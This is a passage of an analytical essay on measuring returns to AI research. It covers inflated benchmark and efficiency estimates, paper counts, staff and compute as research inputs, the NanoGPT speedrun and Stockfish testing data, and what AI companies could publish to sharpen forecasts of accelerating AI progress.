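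Small samples add more uncertainty. For the strictest Transformer comparison, the extremes of the exact 95 per cent intervals for both studies give a range of −5 to +4 per cent a year. A higher h, the share of failed papers that were honest attempts, moves the results closer to zero. If h were four-fifths, the first three rows would lie between −0.4 and +0.9 per cent.

The evidence is too weak to show that the share of published gains that hold up changed before machine-written papers appeared. A reasonable range for the change in that period is −4 to +3 per cent a year, and the share may have fallen faster since then. For a count that grows as fast as ICLR submissions, this range would multiply r by between 0.93 and 1.12.

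## What if the measured progress is inflated as well?

Papers with illusory gains can also inflate g_A, the growth rate of efficiency, if researchers calculate it from published results without checking them. Inflated progress makes r too high, while a falling real share makes it too low. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can give a worse estimate than correcting neither.

### Errors on both sides of the fraction

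Let q be the factor by which published results overstate the true level of the technology. The measured level is then q × A, and it grows at g_A + g_q, where g_q is the growth rate of the inflation. With the paper count m and the real share s as before:

estimated r = (g_A + g_q) / g_m

true r = g_A / (g_m + g_s)

Only a change in the inflation matters. If published results overstate efficiency by half in every year, g_q is zero and r is unaffected.

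Suppose a field's true efficiency grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, but appears to grow at 0.6 when measured by a leaderboard (a public ranking of the best scores on a test). The number of papers grows at 0.5 a year and real effort at 0.4.

| Correction | Growth of A | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Output only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
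| Both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |

The leaderboard overstates progress by a fifth, and the paper count overstates the growth of effort by a quarter. These errors nearly cancel, so the uncorrected estimate of 1.2 is close to the true 1.25. An analyst who reruns the leaderboard entries but leaves the paper count uncorrected gets 1.0, which is much further off.

Correcting only one of the two measures helps only if its error is more than about twice the other's. If measured growth on the leaderboard had been 0.9, the uncorrected estimate would have been 1.8, and correcting only the output would have brought it closer to the truth.

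The audits of published gains were consistent with the real share falling by at most about 4 per cent a year before machine-written papers appeared. If a paper count grows as fast as ICLR submissions, a fall of that size makes it overstate the growth of effort by 12 per cent. A similar error in measured progress would cancel this one, for instance if efficiency really rose 2.7-fold a year while published results indicated a threefold rise.

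### How leaderboards overstate progress

Besiroglu's thesis measured progress by published benchmark scores, the same scores that leaderboards rank. Comparing a new method with a weak baseline does not by itself raise the top score. For years in search-engine research, papers beat weak baselines without beating the record. Weak baselines do inflate measured progress if an analyst adds up the gains that papers claim, or if the first entry on the leaderboard was badly tuned, because later teams can then raise the record by tuning alone.

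Luck also raises the top score. If chance gives each system's score a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 10 equally good systems will score about 0.3 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 0.5, and the best of 1,000 about 0.65. Inflation therefore grows with the number of papers, but slowly.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, saw this effect in a July experiment. It asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model and tracked each agent's best time so far. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested the final version each agent produced, neither version was faster than the starting point.

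Researchers also reuse the same test for years, trying many ideas against it and keeping whatever works, so the surviving methods suit its questions better than new questions. The audit of reasoning models found signs of this in two models. If methods fit the old questions more closely each year, q grows.

Finally, leaderboard scores can rise because laboratories use more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If a laboratory raises a score from 70 to 75 by training the same method with ten times the computing power, an analyst who sees only the scores would count the 5 points as research progress, even though the method has not improved.

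It is also unclear how to turn a score into A. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could use a measure of efficiency directly, or take its logarithm or exponential. They suggest choosing the version for which steady exponential growth in research eventually produces steady exponential growth in A.

### How efficiency measures overstate progress

The alternative is to fix a level of performance and measure the computing power that successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The computing power needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, which they describe as efficiency doubling every 16 months. Other teams can rerun such comparisons and average out the luck, which makes this a better measure of A than a leaderboard, though it can still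 be inflated.

A weak baseline matters more here than on a leaderboard, because the gain is measured from the old method's computing power. Suppose the old method needs 100 units of computing power with poor settings and 50 with good ones, while the new method needs 25. The new method is then twice as efficient, but comparing it with the old method on poor settings makes it look four times as efficient.

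Reusing a test can inflate measured progress when methods or data come to fit that test. Gundlach's essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes attempts to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, by training on less than a third as much text, drawn from a newer web collection. Gundlach warns that the newer text may not be better in general and may simply resemble what HellaSwag tests.

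An analyst who counts only the final training run can miss extra computing power. A company may use a large model to generate training text for a small one, which then seems to need little computing power to train. It may also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training computing power, but such models cost much more to run.

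### Estimates for language models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an objection by Whitfill (2025), who argues that the computing power used to train the models is correlated with their measured efficiency. Correcting for this may cut the total gain about tenfold, but it would lower r by only about 23 per cent, because r depends on the growth rate. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 2,200-fold gain is about 2.0-fold a year.

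Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed the short life of individual tests, which models often master within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, by fitting this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The fit puts all the models on one scale, even if they took different tests. On this scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

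The next step separates better methods from more computing power:

C = k × log F + b

F is the computing power used for training, k measures how much capability rises with it, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but used the same methods and data. They had enough information on three families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Computing power would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to produce the same rise alone, so they estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

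Because k is small, slightly inflated scores greatly inflate the estimate of efficiency. If 0.05 units of the yearly rise in b came from methods that only fit the tests better, b really rose by 0.247 a year, and efficiency grew about 4.3-fold a year. Less than a tenth of the yearly gain in capability would be illusory, but r would be 20 per cent too high.

Similarly, if k is too low, gains from extra computing power look like gains from better methods. Using the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues estimated yearly efficiency gains of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. They distrust the last figure, from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9-fold.

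Erdil and colleagues note that most measures of efficiency are inferred through a model instead of observed, so the estimated history of A depends on the model. If the model leaves out something that raised performance, the estimate wrongly attributes that effect to A.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several other estimates of the yearly gain. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) tenfold. Both estimates cover all the work that goes into a model, not only pretraining, the first and general stage of training. The table shows how each estimate would change r, compared with a threefold gain, if research effort grew at the same rate.

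| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Multiply r by |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9-fold | 2.0 |
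| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The highest estimate gives an r almost six times the lowest. This spread is much larger than the correction for a changing real share, which moved r by at most 12 per cent for a fast-growing count. The estimates differ partly because they cover different work. Dividing a figure for all the work on a model by a count of papers on pretraining would make r too high, because the count leaves out the effort of people who improve the later stages of training.

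### Which changes produced the gains?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They changed one part of a small language model at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training), and measured the computing power each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs (an older type of network) with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold. An analyst who multiplied published gains would therefore overstate the total by a factor of almost three and its growth rate by about half, even if every gain was real.

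Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested. They concluded that much of the rest depends on scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the computing power of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain.

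Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. All the other changes together multiplied it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to a total gain of about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat less than the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the largest models.

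The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation. The baseline could also be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both kinds of network, but they found little research on how to scale up LSTMs and acknowledge that a more extensive search might narrow the gap. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed an older optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until a later study found only a small difference with the right settings.

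Scale dependence makes it harder to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the method and T is training computing power. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 40,000. An analyst who divides capability by T would conclude that efficiency had doubled, although the better method adds nothing without the extra computing power.

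Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence that progress has favoured large models conclusive. The measured gap between the easy and hard targets supports this, but the size of the effect at today's scale is much less certain.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, trained with more computing power each year. These models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. If research effort grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, r for the same models is about 1 with the first comparison and 0 with the second.

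### The GPT-2 speed record

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun measures progress in a way that outsiders can check. Contestants try to train a small language model, with at most about 124 million active parameters, to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight graphics chips, and the same collection of web text. The code for each record is public, so others can rerun it. Training times vary by chance, so a proper check requires averaging many runs.

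In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 in a contest to reduce training time. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or more than sixfold a year. This overstates the pace of research because the contest started from a weak baseline, and much of the early progress came from catching up with known methods. METR traced 6.7-fold of the speed-up to techniques imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing ideas, and only 1.6-fold to the contestants' own inventions.

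Using the original GPT-2 as the baseline removes this effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR's note attributes a nearly identical figure, 707-fold, to an analysis by Parker Whitfill that holds the hardware fixed. That figure includes gains from methods that need fewer calculations and from software that runs each calculation faster on the same chip. METR also cites Gundlach's estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold.

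In both analyses, the number of calculations needed has fallen by about 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 27 to 41-fold in total. The analyses differ in their estimates of how much faster software runs those calculations. If A is based on the number of calculations, r is about half what it would be if A were based on the 700-fold fall in time.

Another widely quoted measure of progress includes savings from cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's calculation that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates that better chips and lower rental prices cut the price of computation roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that saving leaves a gain of about 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. Crediting the whole 600-fold fall to research on methods would raise r by more than half.

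The speedrun therefore suggests slower progress than most estimates for large models. Gundlach's rate of about 1.6-fold a year is close to the 1.58-fold from his earlier experiments on models of this size, which supports the idea that small models have gained less from research than large ones. For 2019 to 2023, though, the speedrun figures imply a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only 2.9-fold. He suspects that some speedrun improvements work only at one size or suit this particular contest, and that the experiments may have missed other real improvements.

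A small fixed target can also understate progress. The speedrun keeps the training text the same, so it does not measure gains from better data. Gundlach estimates that including better data, and better use of it, would raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year, but he considers the data figure hard to interpret. The contest also leaves out the later stages of training, and it cannot show whether a method would help a much larger model more than a small one. Some methods do carry over to larger models, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun that later helped to train the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

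Some progress never appears in papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements behind a 20 per cent fall in the record in 2025 had not been published outside the project's code. Rerunning the record captures these gains, but a paper count misses the work behind them. Companies also keep some improvements secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that these may never spread to the rest of the industry, so a measure of A based on public methods can understate progress inside those companies.

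Measuring progress against a fixed target also misses abilities that were previously out of reach. If an old method could not reach a level of performance with any realistic amount of computing power, the gain from the first method that reaches it is too large to measure. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might strongly understate progress in image classification, although most researchers they spoke to found the figure surprisingly high.

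## What could replace the paper count?

No available series measures AI research effort well, but several avoid the worst weaknesses of a paper count. The most reliable is a full record of the tests that researchers run. The developers of a chess program publish such a record, but leading AI companies do not, so analysts have to combine rough figures on the companies' staff and computing power. Adding computing power to the measure of effort changes r more than removing worthless papers from the count probably would.

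### Tests run: the Stockfish chess program

The developers of Stockfish test proposed changes on Fishtest, a platform that spreads games over many computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research input as the average number of tests completed per day over the previous 30 days. This measure rightly includes failed changes. Illusory gains are less likely than in papers because a change has to beat the current version of the program, not a neglected baseline. A useless change may still pass by luck, but it does not make later versions stronger.

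To measure A, they started from the program's Elo rating, the standard scale of strength in chess. They then worked out how much faster a computer would have to run an old version to make it as strong as a new one. They treated a gain of 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of speed, a conversion that a major contributor to Stockfish recommended. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency.

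These data produced the fitted r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. To check whether the number of tests helps predict progress, Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest. The full law made the later data about 16 times as probable as a version in which tests have no effect (λ = 0). They describe this evidence as weaker than they would like.

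The growth-rate estimate of 2.4 is more than ten standard errors above the fitted value. Better input data could not remove this gap, since both estimates use the same count of tests.

### Why the two Stockfish estimates differ

Dividing the growth rates assumes that a 23 per cent yearly rise in tests can sustain 55 per cent growth in efficiency. With the fitted exponents, the Jones law allows a sustained rate of only 0.39 × 23/0.48, or about 19 per cent. On this reading, Stockfish was still making fast early gains that were bound to slow down.

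The law also shows how long the slowdown takes. Taking logarithms and looking at the change over time gives:

yearly change in log g_A = λ × g_I − β × g_A

When g_A is above its sustainable rate, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. The gap between 1/g_A and its final value shrinks at the rate λ × g_I, which for Stockfish is 0.39 × 0.23, or 9 per cent a year. At that rate the gap takes almost eight years to halve, so a record of about ten years is too short for growth to settle.

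The table shows the path, without random jumps, that the fitted exponents imply if tests grow steadily and efficiency growth averages 55 per cent over the first ten years. The last column is the growth-rate estimate of r that an analyst would get from growth at that moment.

| Time since the start | Growth rate of efficiency, per year | Growth-rate estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 164% | 7.1 |
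| 5 years | 43% | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 30% | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 22% | 0.96 |
| Eventually | 19% | 0.83 |

The true r is 0.83 throughout. The early estimates are too high because total effort grows much faster than daily effort early in a project. If a team runs a steady 1,000 tests a day, the total still doubles in the second year and doubles again by the end of the fourth. Efficiency depends on the total, but the growth-rate estimate divides by the growth in daily tests, which is zero in this case.

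A large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, may also explain part of the gap. Erdil and colleagues chose a form of the law that allows for sudden jumps, so they can attribute some of that gain to chance, while the average growth rate includes all of it.

By the same reasoning, dividing growth rates is safer for computer vision than for linear programming. In computer vision, the number of authors grew at about 64 per cent a year and the median estimate of λ was 1.4, so the gap would halve in less than a year. In linear programming, the number of authors grew at 7 per cent a year and the median λ was 1.3, so the gap would close as slowly as for Stockfish. The growth-rate estimate for linear programming could therefore be far off even if the author count were perfect.

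The fitted value of 0.83 has its own weaknesses. It depends on how Elo points are converted to speed, because r is inversely proportional to the number of points that a doubling of speed is worth. If a doubling were worth 82 points instead of 99, r would be 1. Erdil and colleagues also found that the assumed pattern of random fluctuations substantially affects the estimates.

Counting tests also omits some of the effort. Much of the research behind neural networks took place outside the chess project, so Fishtest has no record of it. Tests per day can also rise because more computers are available, even if nobody spends more time thinking of changes.

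### Research staff

AI companies run many experiments but do not publish a daily count, so outsiders often start with the number of employees. That number includes staff who spend a year on a method that fails and staff whose work is secret, and a company cannot raise it by splitting one project into three papers.

The main weakness of total staff as a measure of research effort is that many employees, such as sales and product staff, do not do research. Suppose a company grows from 100 people to 1,000 while the share in research falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Total staff doubles 3.3 times but research staff only 2.3 times, so using total staff makes the growth-rate estimate of r 30 per cent too low. Paper counts have the same problem when the share of worthless papers changes.

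Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.6 with twofold staff growth and 1.0 with threefold growth. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold. With their efficiency growth rate of 1.1, using staff alone to measure research effort would give an r of about 1.3.

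### Research spending

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages to estimate effort on computer chips. The same method would count failed AI projects at their full cost and give almost no weight to a paper that a language model wrote in an afternoon.

The difficulty for AI is that wages are the wrong price for much of the spending. AI companies spend heavily on computing power, which gets cheaper every year, while researchers do not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtract the growth of an index of all input prices from the growth of spending:

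g_I = g_spending − g_prices

Suppose a company triples its research spending each year and spends two-thirds of it on computing power. Each year wages rise by 10 per cent and the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent. Dividing spending by wages gives a growth rate of about 1.0 for the research input, while dividing it by the full price index gives about 1.3. If efficiency also triples each year, r is 1.1 by the wage method and 0.84 by the index.

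No ready-made price index fits AI research, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Outsiders have used public filings to estimate how much several companies spend on computing power for research, but they do not yet have a time series.

Research on the whole United States economy also suggests that equipment matters. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates the country's stock of research capital from 1968 to 2019 by adding up investment and writing off 15 per cent of the stock each year. The stock grew by 3.4 per cent a year, the number of researchers by 2.1 per cent and spending divided by wages by 2.5 per cent. The number of patents in force grew by 2.4 per cent a year. If that number stands for A, the growth-rate estimate of r is 1.15 with researchers as the input, 0.98 with spending divided by wages and 0.71 with capital.

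Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, and that researchers instead lack the equipment to find them. This conclusion depends partly on their measure of output, the number of new patent applications, which grew by 3.2 per cent a year, almost as fast as capital. The Jones law uses the growth rate of A instead. Applications relative to patents in force grew by only 0.8 per cent a year, so by that measure research productivity per unit of capital fell by about 2.6 per cent a year, twice as fast as productivity per researcher.

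### Experiment compute

Research effort could instead be measured by the computing power used in experiments, which is the equipment that matters most in AI. This measure gives a failed experiment as much weight as a successful one of the same size, and no weight to a paper without experiments. But it also counts wasteful work. If a team tries fifty settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the measure counts the compute for all fifty-one runs, even though the comparison may be uninformative.

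Estimates of how much computing power goes to experiments disagree widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. But the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024.

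These ratios differ by a factor of 27, probably in large part because of their definitions. The higher figure counts all training that did not feed directly into a public product as experiments. Either ratio would work for estimating r if it had stayed constant, because only growth matters, but nobody outside the companies knows whether either ratio did.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew at a log rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold. With efficiency growing at 1.1, using computing power alone to measure research effort gives an r of about 0.85. Their growth figure is based on spending. Because the price of computing power has been falling, the amount OpenAI bought probably grew faster than that, which would make r lower. The estimate of r also assumes that OpenAI's computing power for experiments grew as fast as its computing power for other uses.

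### Can researchers replace computing power?

Measuring research effort by staff alone gives an r above 1, while measuring it by computing power alone gives an r below 1. Combining the two measures requires knowing how far one can replace the other. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them, but they may still have to test their ideas on large models.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. A company that minimises its costs will then use about six times as much computing power per researcher if the elasticity is 2.6, and the same amount if it is zero. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack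 of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back progress. Growiec and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and research capital in the whole economy.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and included staff outside research. They took pay from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of computing power on rental rates for the chips each company probably used.

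They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a year and divided by three. This ratio was The Information's for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

Their baseline calculation relates computing power per researcher to the relative price of the two:

log(K/L) = σ × log(w/p) + constant

The elasticity of substitution measures how much the ratio of research compute to staff changes when pay changes relative to the price of computing power. It was estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. As computing power became cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as expected when compute and staff are substitutes.

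Whitfill and Wu's alternative assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. They therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a company can afford. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing power got cheaper. Adding training compute changed the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

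Whitfill and Wu do not choose between these answers. They think the baseline has better data, but note that if it were right, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ.

The estimate based on large experiments has a serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. It sets research compute at a third of training compute in every year, which assumes that the number of large experiments a company could afford never changed. This also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels out. The result mostly reflects how staff numbers moved with pay and chip prices, and is weak evidence of how many experiments the companies ran.

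When the stock of chips is fixed and only the number of researchers grows, whether progress speeds up depends on the elasticity as well as r. If researchers can easily replace computing power, progress speeds up when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of the research input must be above 1, which is harder to reach. If the elasticity is below 1, more researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress speeds up only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

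### Combining staff and computing power

Ho and Whitfill used the middle case, with an elasticity of 1, for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The research input then grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of computing power and staff. In a competitive market, the right weights are the shares of spending, because a company trying to get the most research for its money shifts spending between chips and staff until the last dollar spent on either is equally useful.

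They guessed that computing power took between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending, and used two-thirds. Computing power grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, so the research input grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. This makes r 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Using staff alone gives a higher r of 1.3, because computing power grew faster than staff and received twice the weight.

If the number of researchers doubles while the chips stay fixed, the combined input rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The return to researchers alone is therefore 0.96/3, or about 0.32. If the share of computing power is 59 or 75 per cent instead, the return is 0.40 or 0.23. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from paper counts also fall below 1 when they apply the same reduction.

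A similar calculation by a researcher who considers a software-only acceleration about as likely as not gave a much higher figure. It assumes that each year efficiency improves 3.5-fold, computing power grows fourfold, and labour grows only 1.6-fold after allowing for falling ability and for people getting in each other's way. The researcher guessed that staff with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing power a weight of 0.4. After a correction to the original arithmetic, r is about 1.5, or about 0.9 if the supply of chips is held constant.

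That result is sensitive to the guess about working speed. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power worked 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times slower, the return with fixed chips would be about 0.72. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, they would work almost 5 times slower. Neither weight comes from an experiment, and the disagreement over the right weight accounts for much of the gap between 0.9 and 0.32.

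Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing how to weight staff against experiment compute by assuming that both tripled each year, so any weighted average of the two also triples. Efficiency triples too, so r is about 1. They leave out the compute used to run AI systems that do research, which they think was small until companies began to use coding agents widely.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the research input is now growing much faster. This inference may be too strong, because in their formula, chips that a company moves from experiments to coding agents add to one input what they take from the other. The research input grows faster only if the company buys more chips or the moved chips do more useful research running coding agents than they did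 running experiments.

### Why computing power matters more than cleaning the count

Removing worthless papers from a count that grows as fast as conference submissions would probably change r by at most about 12 per cent. In the OpenAI figures, measuring research effort by staff and computing power instead of staff alone multiplies r by about 0.74. Holding the chips fixed then cuts r by another two-thirds.

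The real share of papers would have to fall at two-thirds of the count's growth rate to offset that last reduction. Papers double about every 22 months, so the share would have to halve every 2.8 years. None of the audits of published gains suggests that it fell that fast before machine-written papers appeared.

Even a better paper count would not show how much people and computing power each contributed, so it could not be used to predict what would happen if one grew without the other. This is a risk for forecasts like the one in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which takes estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields and calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if nothing else held it back. It treats the need for computing power as a separate and unsettled question.

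### Papers weighted by what happened afterwards

Another approach is to keep the paper count but weight each paper by its citations, by whether its results replicate, or by whether working systems later adopt its methods. All three weights depend on how the work turned out, so the weighted count would measure success rather than effort.

Citations are the easiest replacement to obtain because catalogues such as OpenAlex record them. But a paper that claims a large gain attracts citations from the teams that try its method, including those that find it does not work. If a false result gets 200 citations and ten papers reporting careful failures get 2 each, weighting papers by citations treats the false result as ten times as much effort as all the failures together.

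Citations also rise for reasons unrelated to effort. If the average paper cites 20 others in one year and 40 a decade later, the total number of citations doubles even if the number of papers stays the same. The analyst could correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its year, but then each year's weights add up to that year's number of papers. The weighted total is the same as the paper count, so the weighting matters only for comparing parts of the field.

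Weighting the paper count by replication would remove honest failures along with illusory gains, which would make r too high when failures become more common. Replication data are also scarce. The audits of recommender systems and Transformers tested between 5 and 51 methods each, far too few to weight a whole catalogue of papers.

Adoption is the best evidence that a method works, but it takes years to appear. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in one year, 2,000 two years later and 4,000 two years after that, and one in a hundred eventually enters a working system. An analyst who looks a year after the last group might find all 10 adoptions from the first group, 15 of the eventual 20 from the second and 10 of the eventual 40 from the third. The first and last groups would then show the same number of adopted papers, although the eventual number quadrupled.

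Counting only adoptions within three years of publication would treat every group equally, but the series would end three years before the present. The count would also miss methods that companies use in secret. Even with perfect data, adoption would be a better measure of A than of research effort.

Weighting papers can improve a measure of effort if the weights depend on what a team put in, such as its pay, its working hours or the computing power its experiments used. An analyst could also judge a random sample of papers from each year by the design of their experiments, then multiply that year's count by the share that made a serious attempt. This would estimate the number of serious attempts, including those that failed, but the judges would have to apply the same standard to old and new papers.

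The table compares the candidates. The values of r for AI companies come from growth rates instead of a full fit, so they could be too high for the same reason as the early Stockfish estimates.

| Research input | How illusory or worthless work enters | Available data | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Failed tests count as effort, and false gains rarely survive | Daily record for Stockfish, none published by AI companies | 2.4 by growth rates, 0.83 by full fit |
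| Staff at AI companies | Failed projects count, but so do staff outside research | Rough yearly headcounts for a few companies | 1.3 for OpenAI |
| Spending adjusted for prices | Failed projects count at their full cost | Good for chip makers, scattered for AI companies | About 5 for chips, no series for AI |
| Experiment compute | Wasteful tuning counts as effort | Estimates that disagree on its share of all computing power | 0.85 for OpenAI |
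| Staff and computing power combined | As for staff and compute separately | Growth rates and guessed spending shares | 0.96 for OpenAI, about 1 for leading companies |
| Papers weighted by citations | Popular false results gain weight | Public catalogues | Unknown |
| Papers weighted by replication or adoption | Honest failures disappear | Small audits, and adoption records that arrive late | Unknown, probably too high |

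### What companies could publish

Companies hold the most useful missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could publish without much difficulty. They ask for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, which would show whether research staff grew more slowly than the headcounts suggest. They also ask for spending on computing power for experiments in each area of research over time, and for separate figures on the computing power used to run AI systems for research.

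Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish their total research spending each year, along with their own price index for it. Outsiders could then calculate how fast the research input grew without knowing how the money was divided. To improve the measure of research output, they ask for the training compute of models released after 2024, since estimates of recent efficiency gains depend on it.

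None of these figures would settle whether researchers can replace computing power. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Randomising would avoid the reverse causation that affects the Stockfish estimate, because promising projects would not automatically get more resources. The experiment would be expensive, but using AI systems in place of some human researchers would make it cheaper.

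A survey would be cheaper still. Managers would estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. Suppose they answer that doubling researchers would multiply progress by 1.3 and doubling computing power by 1.5. If the two inputs have an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling both should multiply progress by 1.3 × 1.5, or 1.95. A higher answer would suggest the inputs are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes. The answer for doubling both would also give an estimate of λ, since it should equal 2^λ under the Jones law.

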